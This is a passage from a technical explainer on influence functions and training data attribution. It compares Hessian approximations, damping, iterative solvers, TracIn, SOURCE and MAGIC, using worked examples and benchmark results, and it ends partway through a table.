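The noise is much easier to deal with for the LDS. Vary and colleagues train at least two models per subset, estimate the noise variance from how much those models' outputs differ, and subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left much less bias than averaging 20 runs without it. The correction could also reproduce the usual five-run LDS with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

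The correction can also show when training noise explains little of a low LDS. On WikiText-2, influence functions computed with EK-FAC, a curvature approximation that is practical for large models, had an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset and influence scores averaged over ten models. Removing the effect of training noise would raise that only to about 0.48. Most of the remaining gap to a perfect LDS must come from errors in the influence scores, or from adding them up to predict the effect of removing half the data.

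## How much of the error comes from computing the formula cheaply?

The influence formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which takes too much memory and computation for all but the smallest networks, so researchers approximate it. The choice of approximation can greatly affect how well the scores match retraining. For one image classifier, a common approximation had an LDS of 0.25, while a more accurate one, averaged over several models, reached 0.6. Even accurately computed scores still differ substantially from the results of retraining.

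### Why nobody inverts the full Hessian

A gradient contains one number per parameter, and a Hessian contains one number per pair of parameters. A single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). At the same precision, the model's Hessian would take up 128 million terabytes. Even the Hessian of an image classifier with 2 million parameters would take up 8 terabytes. Standard methods of inverting a matrix also take time proportional to the cube of its width, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time by eight.

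More computing power would not remove all of the error. Inverting the Hessian involves dividing by each of its eigenvalues, and in a trained network many of these are close to zero. A small error in one of them can therefore cause a large error in the score.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

The Hessian of a network's training loss has two parts:

$$H = G + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k(\theta, x_i)$$

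The Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The second contains the curvature of the outputs $f_k$ as functions of the parameters, and it can be negative. Using $G$ alone drops the second term. This makes little difference if the network fits its training data well, because the derivatives $\partial L_i/\partial y_k$ that multiply the output curvature are then close to zero, but it can matter early in training.

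$G$ still has eigenvalues at or near zero, so researchers add damping. Because damping mainly shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions, it can change the order of the examples.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Training example A has gradient $(2, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$. Without the factor $1/N$, A's score is $2/(1+\lambda)$ and B's is $0.1/(0.01+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping.

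| Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

B ranks first until the damping reaches about 0.04, and A ranks first above that. If the loss is quadratic with these curvatures, the undamped scores are correct, but they are sensitive to small changes in curvature. If the second curvature were 0.02 instead of 0.01, B's undamped score would fall from 10 to 5, while its score with a damping of 0.1 would fall only from 0.91 to 0.83.

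### Iterative solvers

A solver can solve $(G + \lambda I)s = \nabla L(q)$ for the vector $s$ without inverting the matrix. The score of each training example is then the dot product of $s$ with that example's gradient, so one solution per query is enough for the whole training set. The solver only needs products of $G$ with a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

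Conjugate gradients treats the equation as the problem of finding the lowest point of a quadratic bowl. In exact arithmetic, it reaches the solution after at most as many steps as there are parameters, but users stop it much earlier. It works poorly when each step uses only a random batch of the data. LiSSA tolerates batches better and repeats a simpler step:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\big[(G + \lambda I)s_k - \nabla L(q)\big]$$

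The step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which slows progress in the flattest directions. In the two-parameter example, starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no damping, A reaches its full score of 2.00 after 20 steps, but B reaches only 0.95, compared with its full score of 10. B reaches 9.93 after 1,000 steps.

Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the extra damping at about $1/(\alpha J)$ after $J$ steps. For 20 steps that is 0.1, and B's score of 0.95 is indeed close to the 0.91 in the table. A user who stops LiSSA early to save time may be using much more damping than intended.

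### EK-FAC

K-FAC, which researchers developed to speed up training, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix by a matrix that is easy to invert. EK-FAC is a corrected version of it. The approximation has three steps:

1. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer that can be inverted separately.
2. It splits each block into two small matrices. In a linear layer, the gradient for one input is the product of the layer's input activations $a$ and the loss gradient $\delta$ at its outputs. K-FAC averages $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ separately and combines the two averages with a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each.
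3. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product but corrects the eigenvalues, by measuring the mean square of the actual gradients along each eigenvector.

Averaging $a$ and $\delta$ separately is accurate only if they are unrelated. If a single weight has $a = \delta = 1$ on half the data and $a = \delta = 0$ on the other half, its mean squared gradient is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.5 and gets 0.25, so its inverse is twice as large as it should be. EK-FAC corrects the 0.25 to 0.5. In a layer with many weights, K-FAC's eigenvectors can also be wrong, and EK-FAC can't fix them.

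### Projection, the empirical Fisher and no curvature

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, makes the gradients shorter instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ that reduces it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving dot products, and then calculates

$$\nabla L(q)^\top P\,(P^\top F P + \lambda I)^{-1} P^\top \nabla L(z)$$

$F$ is the empirical Fisher matrix, the average over training gradients of each gradient times its transpose. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has only 67 million entries.

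For cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the true Fisher matrix, which is the same kind of average but with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical version uses the labels in the data, which can greatly change the weight of an individual example. If a logistic regression gives a label a probability of 0.9, the example's contribution to the true Fisher matrix has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, whatever its label in the data. Its weight in the empirical matrix is 0.01 if the data contain the predicted label and 0.81 if they contain the other one. The two versions are equal on average when the model's probabilities are accurate, but a wrongly labelled example can add far too much curvature along its own gradient, which lowers its score.

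TrackStar, a method for language models, also uses the empirical approach. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it computes its curvature matrix from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries.

Compression also lets a user store gradients and reuse them for later queries. Heo and colleagues use EK-FAC to choose which directions to keep, refine the choice with principal component analysis, and store only the sign of each resulting number, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, this reduced a gradient from 162 megabytes to 384 kilobytes, with an LDS close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. For models with up to 32 billion parameters, they could only check how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's, which can show that compression lost little but not that EK-FAC's own scores are right.

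The approximation that takes the least compute replaces the curvature matrix with the identity, so the score is the dot product of two gradients. In the two-parameter example, A would score 2 and B 0.1, which reverses the undamped ranking.

### Scaling gradients to unit length

Some language-model studies also scale every gradient to length 1, after any adjustment for curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues do this so that a few training examples with very large gradients don't dominate the results. The score then becomes a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.

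Scoring examples by cosine similarity changes what the score measures. Suppose the query's gradient is $(1, 0)$, the curvature is 1 in both directions, and two training examples have the gradients $(10, 10)$ and $(0.1, 0)$. Their ordinary scores are 10 and 0.1, so the formula predicts that removing the first would have a hundred times the effect of removing the second. Their cosine similarities with the query's gradient are 0.71 and 1, so the second ranks higher.

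Scaling only the query's gradient to unit length doesn't change the ranking for that query, since it divides every score by the same number. Scaling each training gradient to unit length can change the ranking, and it removes information about how large each example's effect should be. A cosine similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean that removing the example would change the query's loss by 0.9, or by more than removing an example with a similarity of 0.5. Adding up cosine similarities doesn't predict the effect of removing a group of examples either.

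The scaling could still help in a search for related text, because it can move a memorised passage, whose ordinary score is near zero, to the top of the list. A user should then read the result as a measure of similarity, not a predicted effect.

### Does better curvature improve the scores?

Bae and colleagues found that solver error was tiny compared with the other sources of mismatch. Work on better solvers may still be useful, though, because two papers from 2025 report that more accurate curvature improves agreement with retraining.

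In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. They trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and calculated scores with five matrices: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Instead of damping, they ignored eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value. To measure the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 models on each, or 5,000 models per setting.

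The LDS generally fell with each step away from the Hessian, although the Gauss-Newton matrix was often nearly as good. The table shows each step's share of the total fall in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to layer blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% |
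| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The five methods performed more alike near convergence, so the 47 per cent in the last column is a share of a smaller loss than the percentages in the other columns. The drop in the first row agrees with the theory, because the part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out shrinks as the network fits its data.

The size of a matrix error is a poor predictor of how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused less than 4 per cent of the total approximation error but almost three quarters of the fall in LDS. The share of the fall caused by ignoring curvature between layers was larger in the deeper network, at 26 per cent with eight layers and 9 per cent with one, both after 100 epochs. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models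 or other architectures. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, left out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction in their language models because it did not clearly improve attribution.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested larger networks. Their solver, ASTRA, repeats the same step as LiSSA but multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, so it moves faster in directions with low curvature. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, its first step gives exactly EK-FAC's answer, and later steps remove the error caused by EK-FAC's simplifications. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas LiSSA can take thousands.

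ASTRA did better than EK-FAC at the same damping in almost every setting tested, across several small networks, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The test required fine-tuning 1,000 models for GPT-2 alone. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its influence scores over several trained models often raised the LDS to 0.6.

The largest improvement was on the ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC scores 0.25. EK-FAC makes additional simplifications for convolutional layers, which probably explains much of the difference. Averaging may explain some of it, but it also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. That makes sense if EK-FAC's errors are similar in every model, because averaging can't remove shared errors.

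These results and the small solver error can both be right because they measure different things. Bae and colleagues measured solver error by comparing LiSSA's answer with the exact solution of the same damped Gauss-Newton problem, so it doesn't include any error from layer blocks or Kronecker factors. In their decomposition, ASTRA's gains over EK-FAC come from reducing solver error, which was large in that case.

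The measures also differ. Bae and colleagues measured how far the network's outputs moved after single deletions, while the LDS measures whether scores put random halves of the data in the right order. An error can be small on the first measure and large on the second. Suppose retraining raises the query's loss by 5 whichever example is deleted, and the examples' own effects differ by only 0.05. The shift of 5 makes every prediction badly wrong but doesn't change the order. Solver errors of 0.1 that vary between examples would be small compared with that shift, but they could put the examples in the wrong order.

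Crude curvature approximations were therefore a major source of avoidable error for the ResNet-9, and a smaller one in most of the other networks. But ASTRA solves the damped problem accurately and still gets an LDS of only 0.5 to 0.6. A better solver can't fix the remaining shortfall, because some of it is training noise in the retrained models and the rest must come from the formula's local approximation, the choice of damping or adding up the scores.

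### Sensitivity to settings

The damping value can matter as much as the method. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on an MNIST network, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2. In one test with conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

Some damping can help because errors in low-curvature directions have the largest effect on the scores, especially when a solver has not converged. But these directions also carry useful information, and too much damping removes it along with the errors. In the ASTRA experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues discarded all directions with curvature below a threshold, and the LDS fell as they discarded more.

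The best damping also depends on other settings. In the original TRAK experiments, keeping more numbers per gradient sometimes lowered the LDS, even though it should preserve more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that the damping was too low. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, TRAK did poorly at low damping, but once they tuned the damping, keeping more numbers gave better results. A difference between two methods at their default settings may therefore come more from the defaults than from the methods.

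Even the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, had a large effect. Scores from the fifth epoch were the best on MNIST but poor on the ResNet-9. Later checkpoints sometimes did worse, which is surprising because the formula assumes that training has converged.

Users can't easily tune these settings, because measuring the LDS requires the retraining that influence scores are meant to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping without retraining. They replace the LDS with a smoother version based on Pearson correlation, analyse how it changes with damping, and derive an indicator that users can calculate from the trained model. The indicator worked well across several benchmarks, but it helps choose only the damping.

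Tuning the damping also changes the estimand, because stronger damping keeps the parameters closer to those of the trained model. A user who picks the damping value with the highest LDS is therefore choosing the estimand whose estimates best match retraining.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. Starting from the trained model, they take gradient steps with added random noise, which keeps the parameters moving around nearby values, and record the losses on the training examples and queries along the way. If a training example's loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together, the example counts as helpful.

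The sampled parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution with an added penalty that keeps them near the trained parameters $\theta^s$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2\Big)$$

The Bayesian influence score of example $z$ on query $q$ is the covariance of their losses under this distribution, $\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta), L(q,\theta)\big)$. It equals the rate at which the query's average loss under the distribution initially rises as the weight on $z$ falls from 1.

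The connection with the ordinary formula is easiest to see when the training loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at $\theta^s$. The covariance matrix of the sampled parameters is then $(NH + \gamma I)^{-1}$, because the samples spread further in flatter directions. If the two losses are roughly linear over that range, their covariance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q, \theta^s)^\top \Big(H + \frac{\gamma}{N} I\Big)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^s)$$

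This is the usual influence score with a damping of $\gamma/N$. When the loss isn't quadratic, the covariance also reflects the shape of the loss further from the trained model, which the Hessian doesn't capture. The method works for any differentiable network, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's LDS within the margin of error for larger data sets and did slightly better for smaller ones, but took about five times as long to compute. The Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. They did not compare their method with ASTRA, which improved on EK-FAC most clearly for the same kind of ResNet.

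On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But that test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries, and it didn't include the retraining needed to check whether the scores were accurate. EK-FAC needs a lot of computation up front, which it can reuse across many scores. The Bayesian method has to run every training example through the model at every recorded sampling step, which meant 2,000 times in this test. Its speed advantage would shrink or disappear in a search through millions of documents.

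Sampling also requires the user to choose how strongly to hold the parameters near the trained model and how much weight to give the training loss relative to the noise. These values partly define what the method estimates, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to choose them.

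## What changes when the actual training run is taken into account?

The influence formula uses only the parameters at the end of training. It ignores the number and size of the training steps and when each example was used. Methods that follow the run step by step show that the undamped formula overstates effects along directions where the loss is nearly flat, because training rarely lasts long enough for those effects to develop fully. The most exact of these methods predicts the results of retraining very well in some networks, but only for one run, and it requires several extra training runs per query.

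### What the formula assumes about training

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence functions. They found ways around four and concluded that the fifth, about how far two training runs diverge, limits what influence scores can predict.

The influence function formula doesn't require the loss to be convex. If the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, then after any small enough change in the example's weight, there is exactly one nearby point where the new loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. The usual formula gives the rate at which this point moves as the weight changes. If the trained model was at a strict local minimum, this point is a local minimum of the new loss, but retraining might not end there.

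The Hessian may also have no stable inverse. In their ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was about 0.0001, far too small to offset it. They therefore keep only the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and hold the parameters fixed in all others. This stabilises the calculation but discards the low-curvature directions, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that doing so lowers the LDS.

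The other three assumptions are about the path of training: that it doesn't matter, that the effects of separate steps can be added together, and that a small change to the loss still has a small, proportional effect when the run ends.

### Adding up the steps

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does use the path. Suppose each training step uses one example. TracIn credits that example with however much the query's loss fell during the step, and its score is the sum over all the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples then add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. Because each step is small, the score is approximately

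$$\sum_{t:\,z_t = z} s_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $z_t$ is the example it uses. The practical version evaluates the two gradients at a handful of saved checkpoints. It needs no curvature matrix.

Pruthi and colleagues say that TracIn explains the change in the query's loss between the start and end of training, whereas influence functions approximate the effect of deleting an example and retraining. When the data contain near-copies, they prefer to explain the change over training. For the news article with fifty copies, TracIn can credit every copy that lowered the loss on the reproduced sentence, so a journalist could find the source.

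In one test, Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. TracIn placed more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, and influence functions placed fewer than half there. Both methods used only the last layer of the network, so the result is weak evidence about influence functions computed over a whole network.

TracIn doesn't predict the result of retraining, because the effects of separate steps don't just add up. If an example is missing at step 10, the parameters are different at step 11, and so are the gradients of all the other examples from then on. Schioppa and colleagues derived the term that accounts for these later changes. When they retrained BERT on a slightly altered loss, predictions of the parameters were worse without this term for all but the smallest alteration.

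### Differentiating through the run

Unrolled differentiation includes the missing term. It treats the entire run as one long formula and calculates how the final parameters depend on an example's weight. With gradient descent on the full data set, each step of the downweighted run is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s_t\big[\nabla J(\theta_t) - \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_t)\big]$$

Let $r_t$ be the response after $t$ steps, meaning the rate at which $\theta_t$ changes with $\varepsilon$. Differentiating the update at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the recursion

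$$r_{t+1} = \big(I - s_t \nabla^2 J(\theta_t)\big)\, r_t + s_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t), \qquad r_0 = 0$$

The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps. Positive curvature shrinks these effects, because the other examples pull the parameters back, and negative curvature enlarges them. The second term is the new effect of having less of $z$ in this step, which is the only effect TracIn includes. With random batches, the Hessian is that of the current batch, and the second term appears only when the batch contains $z$. It is then scaled up to compensate for the steps without $z$.

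The recursion is easy to solve for a single parameter if the example's gradient $g$, the curvature $h$ and the step size $s$ all stay constant. After $T$ steps the response is

$$r_T = \frac{g}{h}\big(1 - (1 - sh)^T\big)$$

The influence function gives $g/h$, the value the response approaches if training goes on forever. After 100 steps, the response reaches 63 per cent of that value for $sh = 0.01$, but less than 10 per cent for $sh = 0.001$.

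The table compares the methods for $g = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and $T = 100$.

| Curvature | Actual response | Influence function, no damping | Influence function, damping 0.1 | Adding up the steps, as in TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 10 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 | 10 |

The undamped formula is right along the high-curvature direction and about ten times too large along the flattest one. TracIn is nearly right where the loss is flat but overstates the effect tenfold where the curvature is high, because it leaves out how training on the other examples undoes earlier changes.

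Damping of $1/(sT)$, here 0.1, brings the influence function close to the actual response in all three rows. Stopping LiSSA early has the same effect because its steps follow this recursion, with the query's gradient in place of the example's. Damping therefore makes the matrix invertible and, at the right strength, also approximates a training run of limited length. Low-curvature directions can be both overstated and useful because their effects are real but smaller than the undamped formula predicts. Shrinking these effects therefore works better than removing them.

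### How far two runs drift apart

Even an exact derivative only describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Schioppa and colleagues asked how long such a description stays accurate. They compared two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches, one on the original loss and one on a slightly altered loss, and proved that after $T$ steps

$$\lVert \theta_{\varepsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T} \rVert \le C\varepsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big), \qquad S = \sum_{t<T} s_t$$

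Here $C\varepsilon$ is the most that the alteration can change the gradient at any step, $A$ bounds how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move, and $S$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. As $AS$ rises from 1 to 5, the bracket grows from about 8 to about 22,000.

This is only an upper limit. A bowl-shaped loss satisfies the same conditions, but with it the two runs stay close forever. Experiments are needed to show whether real runs drift apart exponentially.

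Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify sentence sentiment and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the batch order and all other randomness the same. The distance between the two sets of parameters did grow exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the exponential rate also depended on the amount of extra weight. If the effect were proportional to the weight, the rate would have been the same for every weight, so this is evidence against the linear approximation itself.

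They then tested whether the scores predict the results of continued training. They calculated scores at a checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 queries. For each training example, they continued training with a hundredth of its loss subtracted at every step, and measured how much each query's loss differed from its value in an unaltered run. They repeated this with new examples 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet.

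For BERT, the correlation between scores and loss changes was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to disappear. The correlation peaked much higher for a vision transformer trained on the same images, but it faded too, as it did for T5, another language model. BERT's correlation faded more slowly when the model was fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

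Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict only what happens during a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against full retraining is a mistake. They suggest using the scores to correct a trained model by briefly fine-tuning it on influential examples.

The experiments support this for scores calculated at a single checkpoint, but they tested a much larger change than a deletion. If the loss of a batch is an average over its examples, as is usual, one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has an average weight of 1/50,000 per step. Subtracting a hundredth of its loss is a change 500 times as large, and it leaves the image with a negative weight, so training pushes the model to get that image wrong. The effect of a real deletion might stay predictable for longer.

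The scores were also computed from gradients and curvature at the start of the continued training, which become outdated as the parameters change. Outdated derivatives could therefore cause part of the fading, and unrolled differentiation would fix that part. The rest could come from effects that are no longer proportional to the change in weight, which no derivative can capture.

### When unrolling and the influence formula agree

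Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the response from unrolled differentiation converges to the influence-function value plus a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The influence-function part uses the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the flat directions. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, and it assumes that:

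- The run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, they expect the response to grow without limit.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Steps of size $1/t$ are an example.
- The parameters and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and don't change abruptly.
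- At the minima, the gradient of the example's loss has no component in the flat directions, and every other direction has at least some fixed amount of curvature.
- Near the minima, following the gradient in very small steps leads to a minimum fast enough.

If the step sizes sum to infinity, even the low-curvature directions have time to reach their final response. In the single-parameter case, the gap between the actual response and $g/h$ shrinks to zero. The component of the response in flat directions may never settle, and it depends on the history of the run. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, this component is zero throughout training.

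Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by training a regression network on the concrete data and comparing the changes that unrolled differentiation and influence functions predicted at different points in training. The correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller step sizes. The flat component barely affected the predictions, because the query's gradient was almost entirely in the curved directions. But both methods make linear predictions, so their agreement doesn't show that either one matches the result of deleting an example.

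The theorem is compatible with the drift that Schioppa and colleagues observed because the two results describe different conditions. Near a minimum, positive curvature shrinks the effects of earlier steps, so runs that have separated slightly come back together. Where the curvature is negative, they separate faster. In the single-parameter case with $g = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, a curvature of −0.1 produces a response of 17 after 100 steps and about 210,000 after 1,000. The theorem excludes such growth by assuming that the response stays bounded and that the run settles at a minimum. BERT's step size in the drift experiments never shrank, so that run didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

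The theorem is also about an infinitely small change in weight. A run can have a well-behaved response at $\varepsilon = 0$ and still end at a different minimum after a full deletion, so both results can be true of the same network.

### SOURCE: a few checkpoints instead of every step

Exact unrolling takes a lot of computation or storage, because the recursion has to run separately for each training example, and the usual alternative, which works backwards from the query, needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a less demanding approximation called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient, curvature and step size as constant within each. It estimates these averages from six saved checkpoints and uses EK-FAC for the curvature.

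Within a segment of $K$ steps of size $s$, SOURCE multiplies the part of the example's gradient that lies along a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-sK\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

This is the single-parameter formula with an exponential in place of the power. Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own factor of $e^{-sK\sigma}$, the fraction of the earlier effect that survives. With $sK = 10$, 90 per cent of an effect survives a later segment along a direction of curvature 0.01, but almost none survives along a direction of curvature 1.

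With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately the influence function with a damping of $1/(sK)$. The training settings therefore determine the damping, which users of influence functions normally have to choose.

The table shows the LDS for a small network trained on a tenth of FashionMNIST, using random halves of the data.

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores from ten models |
|---|---|---|
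| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

With scores from ten models, SOURCE also had the highest LDS on every other standard benchmark except CIFAR-10. But the influence functions in these tests used a damping of only 0.00000001, so they almost certainly overstated effects along low-curvature directions. Some of SOURCE's advantage probably comes from better damping rather than the segments. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used the damping that SOURCE implies to compute their ASTRA scores, which had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings.

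The clearest evidence for taking the training run into account comes from models that hadn't converged. Bae, Lin and colleagues gave 30 per cent of the FashionMNIST images random labels and trained for only three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In linear and logistic regression, SOURCE's lead was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training continued, as the single-parameter formula predicts. Multiple minima aren't an issue in these regression models, so unfinished training explains the difference.

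SOURCE can also handle training in stages. In one test, a network was trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The aim was to find which first-stage examples affected the final model's performance on the 30-degree digits. The influence formula can't represent the order of the stages, so Bae, Lin and colleagues had to pool all the data for that method. SOURCE scored each first-stage example and reduced its estimated effect to account for the second stage. It did much better than the alternatives. This matters for language models, which usually go through several stages of training.

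SOURCE multiplies the computation of influence functions by about the number of checkpoints it uses, which was six in these experiments. The faster version, which averages the parameters within each segment, takes about three times as much computation as influence functions. Both versions need the intermediate checkpoints and the training settings, so someone who has only the finished model can't use either.

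SOURCE averages over the order of the batches, so it doesn't require a record of when the model saw each example. Its scores can also be averaged over several initialisations. This makes it better suited to predicting how a training procedure would respond on average than to explaining one run. When only a single example was deleted, every method's LDS fell sharply, as one would expect when training noise hides such small effects.

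### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and goes back through the run one step at a time. At each step, it records how much the weight of every example in the batch affected the final result, then calculates how the result depended on the parameters before that step. One backward pass scores all training examples for one query, whereas one pass of the forward recursion covers every query but only one training example.

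To avoid storing every step, MAGIC keeps a small number of checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed for a single query. But those methods can reuse most of their work for further queries, whereas MAGIC repeats the whole computation each time, so a hundred queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs.

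Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by repeatedly removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining with the same initialisation and batch order. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the effect of larger removals is less linear.

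These results qualify the conclusion that influence functions can predict only a few steps. When the derivative accounts for the whole training run, a linear prediction can remain accurate from initialisation to the end of training. But Ilyas and Engstrom trained their ResNet for only 12 epochs, compared with 200 for the ResNet in the drift experiments, so their runs had less time to diverge.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures don't have this property. For the language models, the researchers added a small constant inside a square root in Adam's update to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't score the data used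 in those steps. A developer who wants MAGIC's accuracy may therefore need to plan for it before training, and the results don't show that it would work on a model already trained in the usual way.

### What fixing the random seed changes

Ilyas and Engstrom note that no attribution method can predict the random variation between training runs. Fixing the seed removes this variation, but the question is then about one particular model instead of the average model.

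Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would answer the question about the average model, but each seed requires another training run and another backward pass for every query.

TRAK averages over models to predict the average outcome, so a test on a single seed penalizes it for variation specific to that seed. Part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore exists because the methods are trying to predict different things.

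Fixing the seed and following the whole training run removes the three gaps between ordinary influence scores and retraining, because the comparison then starts from the original initialisation, lasts as long as the original run and uses no damping. This is much closer to the photographer's question about an image generator that was never trained on their work. The remaining error comes from assuming that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the reduction in its weight.

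That error can still be large for memorised examples. In the earlier least-squares spam filter, one word occurs in only one email. Suppose the word's coefficient starts at 0, the value that fits the email perfectly is 1, and each training step moves the coefficient 1 per cent of the remaining distance. Without the email, the coefficient would stay at 0. The table compares the true effect of deleting the email with the prediction from exact unrolled differentiation.

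| Training steps | True drop in the coefficient | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
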